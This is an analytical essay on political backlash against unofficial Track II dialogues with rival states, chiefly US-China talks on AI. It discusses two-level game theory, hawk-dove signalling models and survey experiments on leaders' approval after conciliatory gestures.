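# Domestic political backlash against unofficial engagement with rival states

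## Unofficial contacts with rival states and the attacks they draw

Unofficial contacts between rival states are meetings in which private citizens, usually scientists, scholars or former officials, discuss policy with counterparts from a country that their government treats as an adversary. American and Soviet scientists began meeting this way in 1957 at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. A Senate subcommittee soon investigated the conferences. American and Chinese experts now hold similar meetings about artificial intelligence. The participants have no authority to make commitments, but they hope that what they learn will reach people who have that authority.

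Legislators and commentators often attack people in their own country who make unofficial contact with rival states. Backlash here means public attacks, investigations, legal penalties or loss of funding aimed at people for such contact. How backlash affects later official talks is an open question.

### Who is in the room

Diplomats classify contacts mainly by who attends. Track I contacts are official talks between governments, such as the first US-China government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

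Track II dialogues are policy talks between private citizens of rival states, who have no authority to commit their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Another dialogue met in May 2026, just before Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in Beijing. Thornton and Sparkman (2026) report in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* that its participants disagreed about the causes of U.S.-China tension but agreed on "stabilization" as the realistic near-term aim.

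Track 1.5 dialogue falls between official diplomacy and talks among private citizens. The United States Institute of Peace describes it as a mix of non-governmental experts and government officials who take part in an unofficial capacity. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue fits this description because serving officials attend it in a private capacity. It has brought together people from China, Japan, Russia, the two Koreas and the United States since 1993.

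A back channel is secret contact that a government has authorised. In July 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing to arrange Nixon's visit. He had instructions from the president, which no Track II participant has.

In practice, people use these labels inconsistently. The retired US diplomat Joseph Montville, who put the term "track two diplomacy" into print in 1981, classes the Northeast Asia dialogue as track two, and USIP notes that people often call both Track 1.5 and Track II "back channel" diplomacy. Some contacts also change category partway through. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as a Norwegian scholar's private initiative and ended as a government negotiation. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* concedes that the term "defies easy definition"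 and counts this as partly a strength, because a loose concept suits many situations. But the ambiguity makes cases harder to count. It also matters politically, because the complaint that private citizens lack authority applies to Track II but not to a back channel.

### What officials are supposed to gain

The most obvious product of unofficial contacts is ideas, because outsiders have time to study a problem in depth. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of every element of a problem.

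A more specific account comes from Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. China cut off direct talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran told the reporter of NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the American side then used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials took the results back into formal channels and negotiated there, and Biden and Xi agreed at their 2023 summit to restart the talks. This is better evidence than most, because Beran was the official using the channel. (Beran is also the incoming president of a committee that runs Track II dialogues, so some discount is in order.)

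Personal ties take longer to produce results. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND-published study of Track II in the Middle East and South Asia, estimates that about 750 people took part in Middle Eastern dialogues during the 1990s, some 200 of them from the military. A few participants later reach office, such as a Pakistani general who became ambassador to the United States after attending several dialogues. Kaye therefore advises organisers to invite even hostile participants. Some participants, however, came away with a worse opinion of the adversary.

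Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which runs its own dialogues, told NPR that unofficial dialogues also make policy circles more aware of each side's red lines and how each side reaches decisions. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who attended several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, says people speak more candidly in private because nobody has to produce a consensus for publication.

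Unofficial contacts also give governments deniability. If a retired ambassador suggests a limit on some weapon and the other side reacts badly, the ambassador's government has offered nothing, so the rival gains no concession and opponents at home have no official proposal to attack. Edelman even says that governments have "total deniability" over what comes out of such contacts. Unofficial meetings can also continue when official ones have collapsed.

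Kaye concludes that the dialogues rarely lead to dramatic policy shifts and that any notable influence is likely to take a long time. One concrete result is that India and Pakistan now notify each other of ballistic missile tests, a measure that participants first discussed in Track II forums. In 2024, Biden and Xi reached an understanding that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told NPR that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at Track II level. He may be right, but he took part in the dialogue on military AI, and no one can observe what the two leaders would have done without it.

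### The case against, and the replies

Voters did not choose the participants in Track II talks and cannot remove them. A government bargains best when the other side hears one position from it. If a well-known former official hints that Washington would settle for less, the rival has a reason to hold out and can play the visitors off against the diplomats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew on resentment of such unofficial contacts in April 2026, ahead of a Senate panel with Chinese scientists. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that he attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI".

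Defenders answer that track two is useful precisely because its participants have no mandate. Montville wrote in 1987 that it is "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments, and Edelman similarly says that participants explore ideas and governments can adopt some or none of them. In Beran's example, the private conversations served a government plan. This defense seems sound as long as officials know roughly what the participants are doing and the foreign side knows that the participants cannot commit their government, but it does not cover a former official who lets the hosts believe otherwise.

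The asymmetry between the two delegations is harder to wave away. A Chinese professor who discusses security with Americans probably does so with permission and has a good deal to lose by straying from the official line. The Americans give their own opinions and contradict each other in front of their guests. On this view one side delivers a message and collects information while the other side mistakes the message for a conversation. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, describes Chinese technology companies refusing to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress, and observers took the refusal as a sign of a new approach in Beijing. If they read it correctly, state policy decides who may meet whom. (The companies may simply have been nervous. The US had just accused one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of misusing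 an American company's models.)

The best reply accepts that Chinese participants speak for the state. That makes them informative about it, whereas wholly independent participants could say little about what Beijing would accept. Kennedy says Track II needs some government support on both sides to work. Americans should therefore treat what they hear as a signal that someone may have chosen to send. Shanahan reports that Chinese participants now concede that they are "not at parity" with the US in some areas of AI and that dialogue is too important to forgo. They may be speaking candidly or saying what Beijing would like Americans to believe, and nothing said inside the meeting can settle which.

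Critics add that an authoritarian government will use any meeting as propaganda. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* recently made a sharp version of this argument about an official summit, describing how Xi scored propaganda points in May 2026 by getting Trump to fawn over the gardens of Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound. State media could do something similar, on a smaller scale, with a famous scientist or a former cabinet secretary. The argument is weak against closed meetings, which produce no photographs or communiqué, but stronger against dialogues that seek an audience. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recounts, for instance, that the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued public statements from Ditchley and Beijing, and that the Beijing statement set "red lines" for behaviour such as AI systems replicating themselves or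 deceiving regulators. Organisers who want to influence public opinion have to accept some of this risk.

A more practical worry is that these contacts could transfer technology. Export controls can stop a shipment of chips, but they are poorly suited to stopping an expert from explaining over dinner why one approach failed and another worked. Much of what makes an AI laboratory effective is this kind of know-how, and safety research can also help make a system more capable.

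Still, policy meetings are a small part of US-Chinese contact. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, and that China overtook the UK as the largest US partner in 2017. Anyone worried about leakage therefore has more reason to look at laboratories and joint papers than at policy meetings. Information also flows to the US. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argues in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that talking gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures. Chu was defending official dialogue, and private visitors presumably see less. Neither side has measured the net flow, which surely depends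 on the agenda, since discussing crisis hotlines gives away less than discussing training methods.

The last objection is the moral one that sitting down as equals with representatives of a government that jails its critics treats that government as a normal partner, giving it respectability without requiring it to change. Defenders of contact say that it expresses an interest, not approval. Edelman describes the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as based on mutual interest without mutual trust. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said more bluntly in November 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). It is also odd to worry about the prestige a seminar confers when presidents attend state banquets. But none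 of this will persuade someone who also objects to the banquets, and evidence about diplomatic results cannot refute the view that contact is a form of complicity.

Positions in these disputes are more varied than simply being for or against China. In a Carnegie Endowment article, Singer (2026), who convenes Track II dialogues on AI, thinks 2026 is a much better time for AI diplomacy than 2024, but rejects any deal that would ease controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Congress is also split. In September 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats issued a press release titled *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*.

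### The instruments of attack

Opponents of a contact can do more than argue. In rising order of formal severity, they can use:

1. Press criticism. A politician or columnist names the participants and questions their judgement or loyalty.
2. Letters. A legislator writes to a university, foundation or agency and asks it to explain a contact or end it. The letter has no legal force, but the recipient may depend on public money.
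3. Hearings. A committee examines the contact in public, with witnesses of its own choosing.
4. Subpoenas. The committee compels testimony or documents, such as lists of participants and donors, and anyone who refuses risks a charge of contempt.
5. Visa refusals. The government keeps the foreign participants out, so the organisers must move the meeting abroad or cancel it.
6. Funding bans. The legislature forbids agencies to spend money on a whole class of contacts, whatever any individual participant has done.
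7. Prosecution. In the United States the obvious statute is the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids citizens to deal with a foreign government, without authority, in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with their own.

The ranking orders attacks by penalty, which may not match the damage they do. A hostile letter may lead a university's lawyers to stop a trip that no law forbids. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful contacts because they fear investigation or attack. A letter to one university can therefore deter people it never mentioned, whereas a visa refusal may stop one meeting without frightening anyone.

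### Two claims, and what would count as an outcome

The obstruction claim is that backlash against unofficial contacts makes later official talks harder to start. Participants drop out, so officials lose the ideas and acquaintances described above, and officials who watch the attacks conclude that talking to the rival is politically damaging. Kaye's study supports part of this. Kaye warns that opposition groups can use cooperation with an adversary as "political ammunition" and observes that Middle Eastern organisers are very wary of publicity for that reason. However, Kaye was writing about vulnerable regimes short of legitimacy, and an American administration is in a different position.

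According to the preparation claim, unofficial work done beforehand helps officials start talks and defend them at home. Montville (2006), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, quotes an early version from 1987, which says that track two should educate public opinion and so make it "safer for political leaders to take risks for peace." The claim conflates two kinds of preparation. One privately gives officials drafts, contacts and a sense of what the other side will accept. The other wins over the wider public, and Montville calls it the most neglected part of the concept. Kaye likewise found that ideas seldom spread beyond the elites who attended. Organisers who fear a backlash can keep briefing officials in secret, but they can hardly educate the public that way.

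Both claims could be true at once. Testing them requires knowing not only whether official talks began in each case, but also how late they began, how broad their agenda was, and whether they collapsed.

The Geneva talks show why all four are needed. AI was on the agenda of a Biden–Xi summit in 2023, and officials met fairly promptly, the following May. But each side had come to discuss something different, and the talks did not last. Ryan Hass, a former US official who works on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says that the Biden administration tried once and that the result was "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". Trump and Xi did not agree on a new round until May 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges between the two governments that September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that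 the leaders' Washington summit ended days later without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk.

Hass's diagnosis partly supports the preparation claim. But the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already been running for about five years when the officials met in Geneva, and their meeting was still unprepared. Private work helps only if someone carries it into government, through briefings, memos or people who change jobs, and if officials then agree on an agenda themselves.

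### Why cause is hard to establish

Rival great powers open official talks on a new technology perhaps once in a generation, and the leaders, the technology and the state of the rivalry differ each time. The cases are too few and too different to average meaningfully.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Many dialogues are confidential and usually become known because a participant chooses to talk, and people are more willing to talk about a success. Dialogues that achieved nothing tend to go unrecorded, which makes the evidence for the preparation claim look stronger than it is. Meetings that organisers quietly dropped for fear of a subpoena also go unrecorded, and this hides the damage that the obstruction claim predicts.

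A worse difficulty is that general hostility between two states can produce both the backlash and the absence of talks. In an invented example, a country passes through ten tense years and ten calm ones. Official talks begin in two of the tense years and eight of the calm ones. Critics attack private contacts in eight of the tense years and two of the calm ones, and the attacks have no effect on the talks. On average, talks will then begin in 3.2 of the ten years with attacks (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8) and in 6.8 of the ten years without them (2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.8). This comparison would wrongly suggest that backlash cuts the rate by more than half. Comparing tense years only with other tense years would correct the error, but the real record may contain hardly any tense years without attacks.

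The claim that unofficial dialogues prepare the way for official talks is hard to test, because governments that already want to negotiate are more likely both to tolerate private dialogues and to open official ones. According to a Princeton University report on US-supported Track II, which names Syria, Lebanon and Bahrain, such dialogue is less useful where the parties do not believe negotiation is in their interest. If so, willingness to negotiate may explain much of the success that participants credit to their own groundwork. Critics also have little reason to attack a dialogue that nobody listens to, so they may attack hardest when official talks are close, which would make the backlash look harmless or even helpful.

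Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, reviewed the evidence on whether unofficial dialogues work and found it incomplete and partly dubious. They concentrated on escalated conflicts between identity groups, so their firmer findings may not apply to two nuclear powers at odds over chips and AI. The best evidence would be a document in which an official turns down a meeting because of the attacks, or copies a proposal from a private dialogue, but governments usually keep such documents closed for decades.

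## Theory: how political attacks could block official talks, and how preparation could protect them

Political scientists have modeled what leaders weigh when deciding whether to deal with a rival state. These models include leaders, voters and foreign governments, but not the scientists and former officials who attend Track II meetings, so applying them to attacks on those people requires an extra inference.

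### Deals that can survive at home

The usual starting point is the two-level game, in which a leader bargains abroad and at home at the same time and any deal must satisfy both audiences. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls negotiation between governments Level I and ratification at home Level II. The "win-set" is all the Level I agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. This vote can be informal. Putnam counts it as a failure to ratify if labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated.

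A deal has to lie inside both countries' win-sets. In an invented example, the possible terms run from 0 (everything China wants) to 100 (everything the United States wants). Americans will accept anything from 40 up and the Chinese anything up to 60, so the negotiators can settle anywhere from 40 to 60. If critics persuade Americans to hold out for 55, a deal is still possible and will be better for the United States. If they push the minimum to 65, no terms are acceptable to both countries.

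Domestic opposition can help a negotiator win concessions, unless it is strong enough to block the agreement. American officials used it as leverage when they warned Panama that the canal treaty had to satisfy sixty-seven senators.

Leaders can open talks without a vote, but they anticipate rejection at home. Putnam notes that this expectation can end negotiations before anyone has formally decided anything. For example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages in the 1980s, but their negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public.

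Backlash can shrink a win-set by bringing people into the debate who would lose little if there were no deal. They are the hardest to please because people judge a proposed deal against having no deal at all. Putnam observes that politicising an issue often brings in such people. An attack on a few scientists for meeting Chinese colleagues could do the same, by drawing in voters who had never thought about AI diplomacy and see no harm in doing without it.

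How much this matters depends on the issue. On some issues, everyone at home wants the same thing and people differ only in how much deadlock they would risk to get it. Putnam puts the SALT arms talks in this group, where hard-line opposition simply makes agreement less likely. On other issues, domestic interests conflict, and that division can help negotiators reach agreement. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, a minority inside each government already favoured what the other governments were demanding, and the summit let those minorities win. An AI incident hotline looks like the SALT case. A bargain that touched chip exports might divide American companies from security officials, which would give negotiators more room to reach a deal.

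Unofficial work can widen a win-set by persuading people that the lack of an agreement is dangerous, or by finding a package that more of them can accept. It can also show how large the win-set already is. Putnam reports that governments are generally bad at judging each other's domestic politics, and negotiators have a motive to understate what they could get approved at home. A retired official who knows Congress well may give Chinese participants a more accurate picture than an American diplomat would.

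But accuracy can also hurt negotiators, because a rival who knows that their win-set is large will demand more. Putnam also notes that making the public at home more open to a deal can make a negotiator look less firm abroad. So even an official who has no objection to talks may want private citizens to keep quiet.

Messages from abroad can also change opinion at home, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. The effect can be negative, and Putnam expects this more often when the public regards the source as an adversary. Chinese scientists who warn Americans about AI might therefore convince their American colleagues but annoy many other people. Putnam's article contains little about direct contact between domestic players in the two countries, such as Track II dialogues. In its basic model, the chief negotiator is the only formal link between the levels, and Putnam left direct contact to later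 work.

Researchers disagree about whether domestic opponents strengthen a negotiator once talks are under way. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* models a conciliatory government that faces a hard-line opposition. The rival state prefers dealing with this government to its likely successor, so it concedes more to keep the government in office. *A Two-Level Analysis of Israel's Strategy toward Peace during the 1990s* concludes instead that internal opposition weakened Israel's bargaining position because its neighbours could see the divisions. Both could be right, since an opposition that blocks concessions makes a government's refusals believable, but visible division makes its threats hard to believe.

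### Why a hawk's endorsement carries information

A hawk is a politician known for favouring toughness towards a rival, and a dove is one known for favouring conciliation. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) explain why hawks sometimes carry out the doves' policies. Politicians in office know more than voters about the state of the world. They cannot simply tell voters what they know, because voters are also unsure how far ideology drives politicians.

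An earlier draft with the same title, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), contains a version that is simple enough to work through by hand. Applied to a rivalry, it runs as follows:

1. Conditions favour conciliation with probability q, favour toughness with the same probability q, and otherwise favour leaving policy alone. The leader sees which is true and voters do not.
2. The leader proposes conciliation, proposes toughness or does nothing. Voters approve or reject any proposal.
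3. The typical voter wants whatever the conditions favour. A dove leans towards conciliation strongly enough to propose it in neutral conditions too. A hawk leans the other way, and proposes conciliation only when conditions really favour it.

Voters in the model infer conditions from the proposal and who makes it. If a hawk proposes conciliation, they can be certain that conditions favour it. If a dove does, conditions may be favourable or merely neutral, and the probability that they are favourable is q / (1 − q). If q is 0.2, for example, that probability is 25 per cent. Voters gain as much from a well-timed conciliation as they lose from one in neutral conditions, so they approve only if the probability exceeds one half, which requires q to be above one third. Below that level, they reject every conciliatory proposal from a dove, including the sound ones. Cukierman and Tommasi liken this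 to crying wolf.

Their other version replaces the yes-or-no vote with an election. An incumbent who moves towards the opposing party's position wins votes by getting closer to the centre. But voters also take the move as a sign that the world has changed in a way that suits the opposing party, which loses the incumbent votes. Let V be the variance of changes in the world, W the variance of shifts inside the party, and θ = V / (V + W). Voters treat each unit of movement as 2θ units of news about the world, so moving wins more votes than it loses when 2θ is below 1, that is, when W exceeds V.

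In this version, each party remains more likely to carry out moderate versions of its own policies, and the party that usually opposes a policy has the advantage only when the policy is extreme. Policy reversals should therefore be large and rare. A working-level meeting on AI accidents is a modest step, so if the model is right, a dove has no special handicap in arranging one. The handicap should appear with larger steps, such as a treaty that limits the training of AI systems.

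The evidence for the model is narrower than its fame suggests. Much of the evidence in the 1995 draft concerns economic policy, such as a survey in which right-wing governments had carried out only three of thirteen market-oriented reforms. The draft also describes applying the land-for-peace version to Nixon, who gave the paper its title, as "stretching the application". Survey experiments have since tested the idea directly on foreign policy.

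An endorsement also doesn't help where people disagree about values. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, separate issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. The worry that scientists will leak useful techniques is mostly about information, so a hawk's assurance might settle it. But people who think that meeting with the Chinese government is complicity are objecting on the basis of values, and they will probably conclude that the hawk has sold out.

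### Learning whether the rival will cooperate

*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that do not know each other's preferences and have two periods in which to learn whether mutual cooperation is possible. A first attempt at cooperation is thus partly an experiment, and the rival may exploit it.

One good result gives a leader only limited evidence that a rival is sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader sees a 40 per cent chance that the rival wants lasting cooperation. A sincere rival would certainly reciprocate, and an insincere one would do so half the time to gain more later. If the rival reciprocates, the chance that it is sincere rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57 per cent. A leader who faces voters at that point must defend a policy that could still easily fail.

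Hawks may have an advantage here too. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, credits Schultz with observing that diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party towards the political centre, which may appeal to the median voter. This hawk benefits from appearing more moderate, which could happen even if the policy is a poor one, whereas Cukierman and Tommasi's hawk benefits because voters learn something about the policy.

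A rapprochement needs two leaders, however, and Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that conciliatory hawks may face liabilities abroad that offset their advantage at home. Goldfien argues that a hawk's credibility at home matters most when voters can remove the leader. A dove whom voters cannot remove is free to act on a sincere wish for cooperation and is an attractive partner to foreign governments. Even autocrats who answer to powerful insiders gain little from a hawkish reputation, because those insiders know foreign affairs too well to need the signal. By this logic, US-China talks are most promising between an American hawk and a Chinese dove, and political attacks on contact do damage mainly on the American side.

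Goldfien tests the argument on Reagan and Gorbachev and on Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, the leaders who made peace between Israel and Egypt. Both pairs consist of an elected hawk and an unelected dove, and both succeeded, so the cases can show how such a pairing works but not that other pairings fail. Goldfien classes Sadat as a dove, while Cukierman and Tommasi list him among the hawks because he had fought Israel relatively effectively. A theory about hawks and doves becomes very hard to refute if scholars can classify a leader either way after the event.

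### How an attack on private citizens could stop officials

Political attacks could block official talks most directly by making them politically risky for the leader. Opponents who have called a scientist naive or disloyal for meeting Chinese experts can make the same accusation when officials meet those experts. Putnam expects leaders to avoid deals that would use up political capital or split their existing supporters, even when the deal could pass. Goldfien cites research finding that voters punish leaders who seem to cooperate too much with a rival, and that dovish leaders may pursue diplomacy when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If backlash works this way, it might only delay talks until the leader feels politically safe.

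Attacks also drive participants away, though this effect takes longer to become visible. People who hold security clearances, depend on government grants or hope for a government job have the most to lose, and they are also the most likely to carry what they learn into government. If others replace them, a dialogue could lose most of its value to officials without any drop in the number of meetings or participants.

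Political attacks on a group can sometimes discredit the ideas it supports. If a plan for joint testing of AI systems becomes closely associated with a group that Congress has just denounced, officials may avoid it even if they had thought of it independently. This narrows the agenda for official talks more than it prevents them, and officials can sometimes get around the problem by renaming the plan.

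Political attacks on unofficial talks may also make the rival doubt that a government can keep its promises. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks a promise because it cannot get it accepted at home, rather than by choice. Fear of involuntary defection lowers the value of any agreement, so the other side asks for more in return. This fear was a key obstacle to economic coordination in 1985–87, because German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could deliver any budget cuts it promised. If Congress attacks a professor for attending a seminar, Beijing may reasonably doubt that the Senate would approve a treaty. It may also feign doubt, which Putnam notes can extract a better offer.

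### What preparation could offset

Testing a proposal beforehand helps officials find some objections before they come up in public. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund met strong opposition in Italy to its demands for austerity. Its negotiator consulted the unions and left-wing leaders directly, then recast the proposal around long-term investment without dropping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the revised version at first, but a split in the party later ended that support. Putnam cites this as an example of widening the other side's win-set.

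Trained people know the subject and their foreign counterparts, so talks are less likely to fail through confusion once they begin. The models give no reason to think that this makes talks more popular.

Respected defenders might protect official talks from political attacks, but only if voters would expect them to oppose the talks. The theory of the hawk's advantage draws on work by the political scientist Randall Calvert, who showed that advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. Voters therefore learn a good deal when a general with a record of hostility to Beijing endorses talks, but almost nothing when a scientist who has attended dialogues for twenty years does so. Track II organisers tend to recruit people who like dialogue, and these people make less persuasive defenders. Hawks may also become less persuasive if they keep attending, because voters will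 stop seeing them as hawks.

Private meetings can also supply evidence that the rival is serious. In terms of Schultz's model, because these meetings are deniable, a government can learn something about the rival's intentions before it risks an official attempt. If backlash ends the meetings, the government has to learn this in public. Friendly words alone are weak evidence, because an insincere rival can offer them just as easily. The evidence is stronger when the rival gives something up, for example by sharing test results that embarrass one of its own companies.

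### A worked example

One simple rule combines all of these effects. A leader opens talks if p × B exceeds C, where p is the probability that the talks succeed, B is what success is worth to the leader and C is the political damage the leader suffers by trying. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of any real case.

| Situation | p × B | C | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack and no preparation | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 2 | +1 |
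| An attack costs the leader 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Same attack, but preparation lifts p to 0.45 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Same attack, but the preparation provokes a further attack costing 1 | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| A hawk bears a quarter of the first attack's cost, with no preparation | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

Preparation in this example is worth 1.5 to the leader, so it helps on balance if the extra attacks it provokes take away less than 1.5. In the fourth case, it raises the net from −1 to −0.5, but the talks still do not open. A researcher who recorded only whether talks began would conclude that the preparation had achieved nothing.

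An attack changes the decision only if the leader was already close to undecided about holding talks. If success were worth 20 instead of 10, the leader would go ahead under the first attack without any preparation, with a net of +2. This is one reason to expect mixed evidence on the obstruction claim even if it is true, since attacks won't change the decisions of leaders who badly want talks or of those who don't want them.

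The table may also understate the attack's effect, because it holds p constant. If the attack drives away participants and p falls to 0.2, the net drops to −2. Preparation that adds 0.15 to p then raises the net only to −0.5.

The hawk in the last row benefits from a lower cost. Cukierman and Tommasi's hawk would benefit mainly from a higher p, because voters are more willing to approve the result. If p rose to 0.5, even a hawk who bore the full cost of the attack would come out at +1.

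### What would count against each model

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam | Official talks become rarer or later after an attack draws in groups that lose little from having no deal. | Leaders open talks just as readily after such an attack, although the stakes have not changed. |
| Cukierman and Tommasi | Voters trust a hawk's conciliatory proposal more than a dove's, above all when the step is large. | The hawk keeps the same advantage among voters who already know the facts. |
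| Schultz | A rival's early response changes what the other state expects from it later. | Governments expect the same of a rival whether or not it reciprocated. |
| Goldfien | Hawks make peace more reliably in democracies, and doves do so in autocracies. | Autocratic hawks reach rapprochement as often as autocratic doves. |
| The p × B > C rule | Attacks change the decisions of leaders who were close to indifferent. | Attacks stop leaders who had a great deal to gain, or fail to stop those who were wavering. |

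Putnam's model is the easiest to reconcile with contrary evidence. A small win-set can explain why talks failed after an attack, but it can also explain why they succeeded on good terms, because it gives a negotiator a bargaining advantage. The only way to prevent this is to measure the win-set before the outcome is known, for instance by counting likely votes in the Senate. That is feasible for a treaty but much harder for a first meeting on AI, which nobody votes on and which a leader can drop without telling anyone.

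## Survey experiments: which leaders pay a price for talking to an adversary

Survey experiments can measure how much approval a leader loses by approaching a rival, even when no real talks have taken place. Researchers write a short story about a leader and vary one or two details, such as whether the leader has a reputation as a hawk or a dove. Each respondent reads one randomly assigned version, then answers the same question as everyone else, usually whether they approve of the leader. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a gap in approval too large to be chance must come from the detail that changed.

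Historical cases don't allow a fair comparison of hawks and doves. If overtures are riskier for doves, doves will tend to make them only when they expect the rival to respond well, so the doves in the record will look more successful than doves in general would be. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about a dove or a hawk. Both groups also answer in the same year, so the comparison isn't distorted by differences between tense and calm years.

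### Peace gestures cost doves more

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used a series of these experiments to test whether hawks have an advantage at home. One of them, described for general readers in Mattes and Weeks (2018), surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Participants read about a fictional President Richards, who governs in 2027 amid severe tension with China over the Arctic. The story presented Richards as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Richards withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic in half the versions, and left policy unchanged in the other half.

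Mattes and Weeks found that the gesture raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by only 12, giving the hawk a 23-point advantage. That figure comes from comparing four groups of roughly 300 people each. If the groups were equal in size and disapproval was near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 34 points.

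Respondents then learned how China had reacted and gave their opinion of Richards again. If China had taken advantage of the gesture, approval fell for both the hawk and the dove, but it fell more for the dove. If China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, while the dove still lost some.

This complicates the preparation claim. Groundwork that makes talks more likely to succeed would raise voters' approval of a hawk somewhat, but a dove would still lose approval for having tried. A dove may want the agreement badly enough to accept that loss. To protect a dove's approval, the groundwork would have to make the attempt itself look less dangerous.

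Mattes and Weeks found support for both explanations theorists had offered. Voters were more confident in a policy of reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's model implies, and were more likely to see the conciliatory hawk as a moderate, as Schultz argued.

How far this applies to talks on AI is less clear. Richards gives up a military position before China has offered anything. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, doves have no special handicap when the step is smaller, but the story has no version with a smaller step. Nobody in the story attacks the president, so the 35 points reflect respondents' own reactions and don't measure backlash. A campaign by hostile senators might add to the damage, or it might mostly repeat objections that voters had already thought of. Respondents also gave both verdicts in one sitting, so the experiment can't show whether the damage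 would have lasted until an election.

Respondents also learn from the story what kind of president they are judging, which real voters may not know. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were hawks or doves themselves, without defining the words, about half were unsure. The labels can also affect people's answers. YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) surveyed 1,107 adult citizens between 6 and 9 March about military force. Twenty per cent called themselves hawks, but only 14 per cent took the same position when the question left out the label. The dove label had the opposite effect, reducing the share from 46 to 38 per cent. A researcher who calls a president a dove may therefore be measuring dislike of the word as well as distrust of the policy.

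### The rival's public prefers a dove

Mattes and Weeks ran two further experiments, with 2,389 Americans in April 2021 and 2,186 in May, to test their claim that being a hawk is a liability abroad. They registered their hypotheses in advance. This time a fictional Russian leader closed military bases in the Arctic, and respondents decided whether the United States should close some of its own. Half of them read that the Russian leader favoured military solutions over diplomatic ones, and half read the reverse.

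| Stronger side in the Arctic | Russian gesture | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Russia | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

After the smaller gesture, respondents in both experiments were 31 points more likely to believe that the Russian leader wanted peace if he was a dove. But where Russia remained the stronger side, believing him made little difference, because hardly any respondents wanted to cut American bases while the United States was weaker. Mattes and Weeks had also expected a larger gesture to narrow the gap between hawks and doves, since a leader who didn't want peace would be unlikely to close five bases out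 of seven. The larger gesture raised support for both, but the gap stayed about the same.

But these respondents were Americans judging a Russian, so the results don't show that Chinese citizens would judge an American the same way, or that the Chinese leadership would care.

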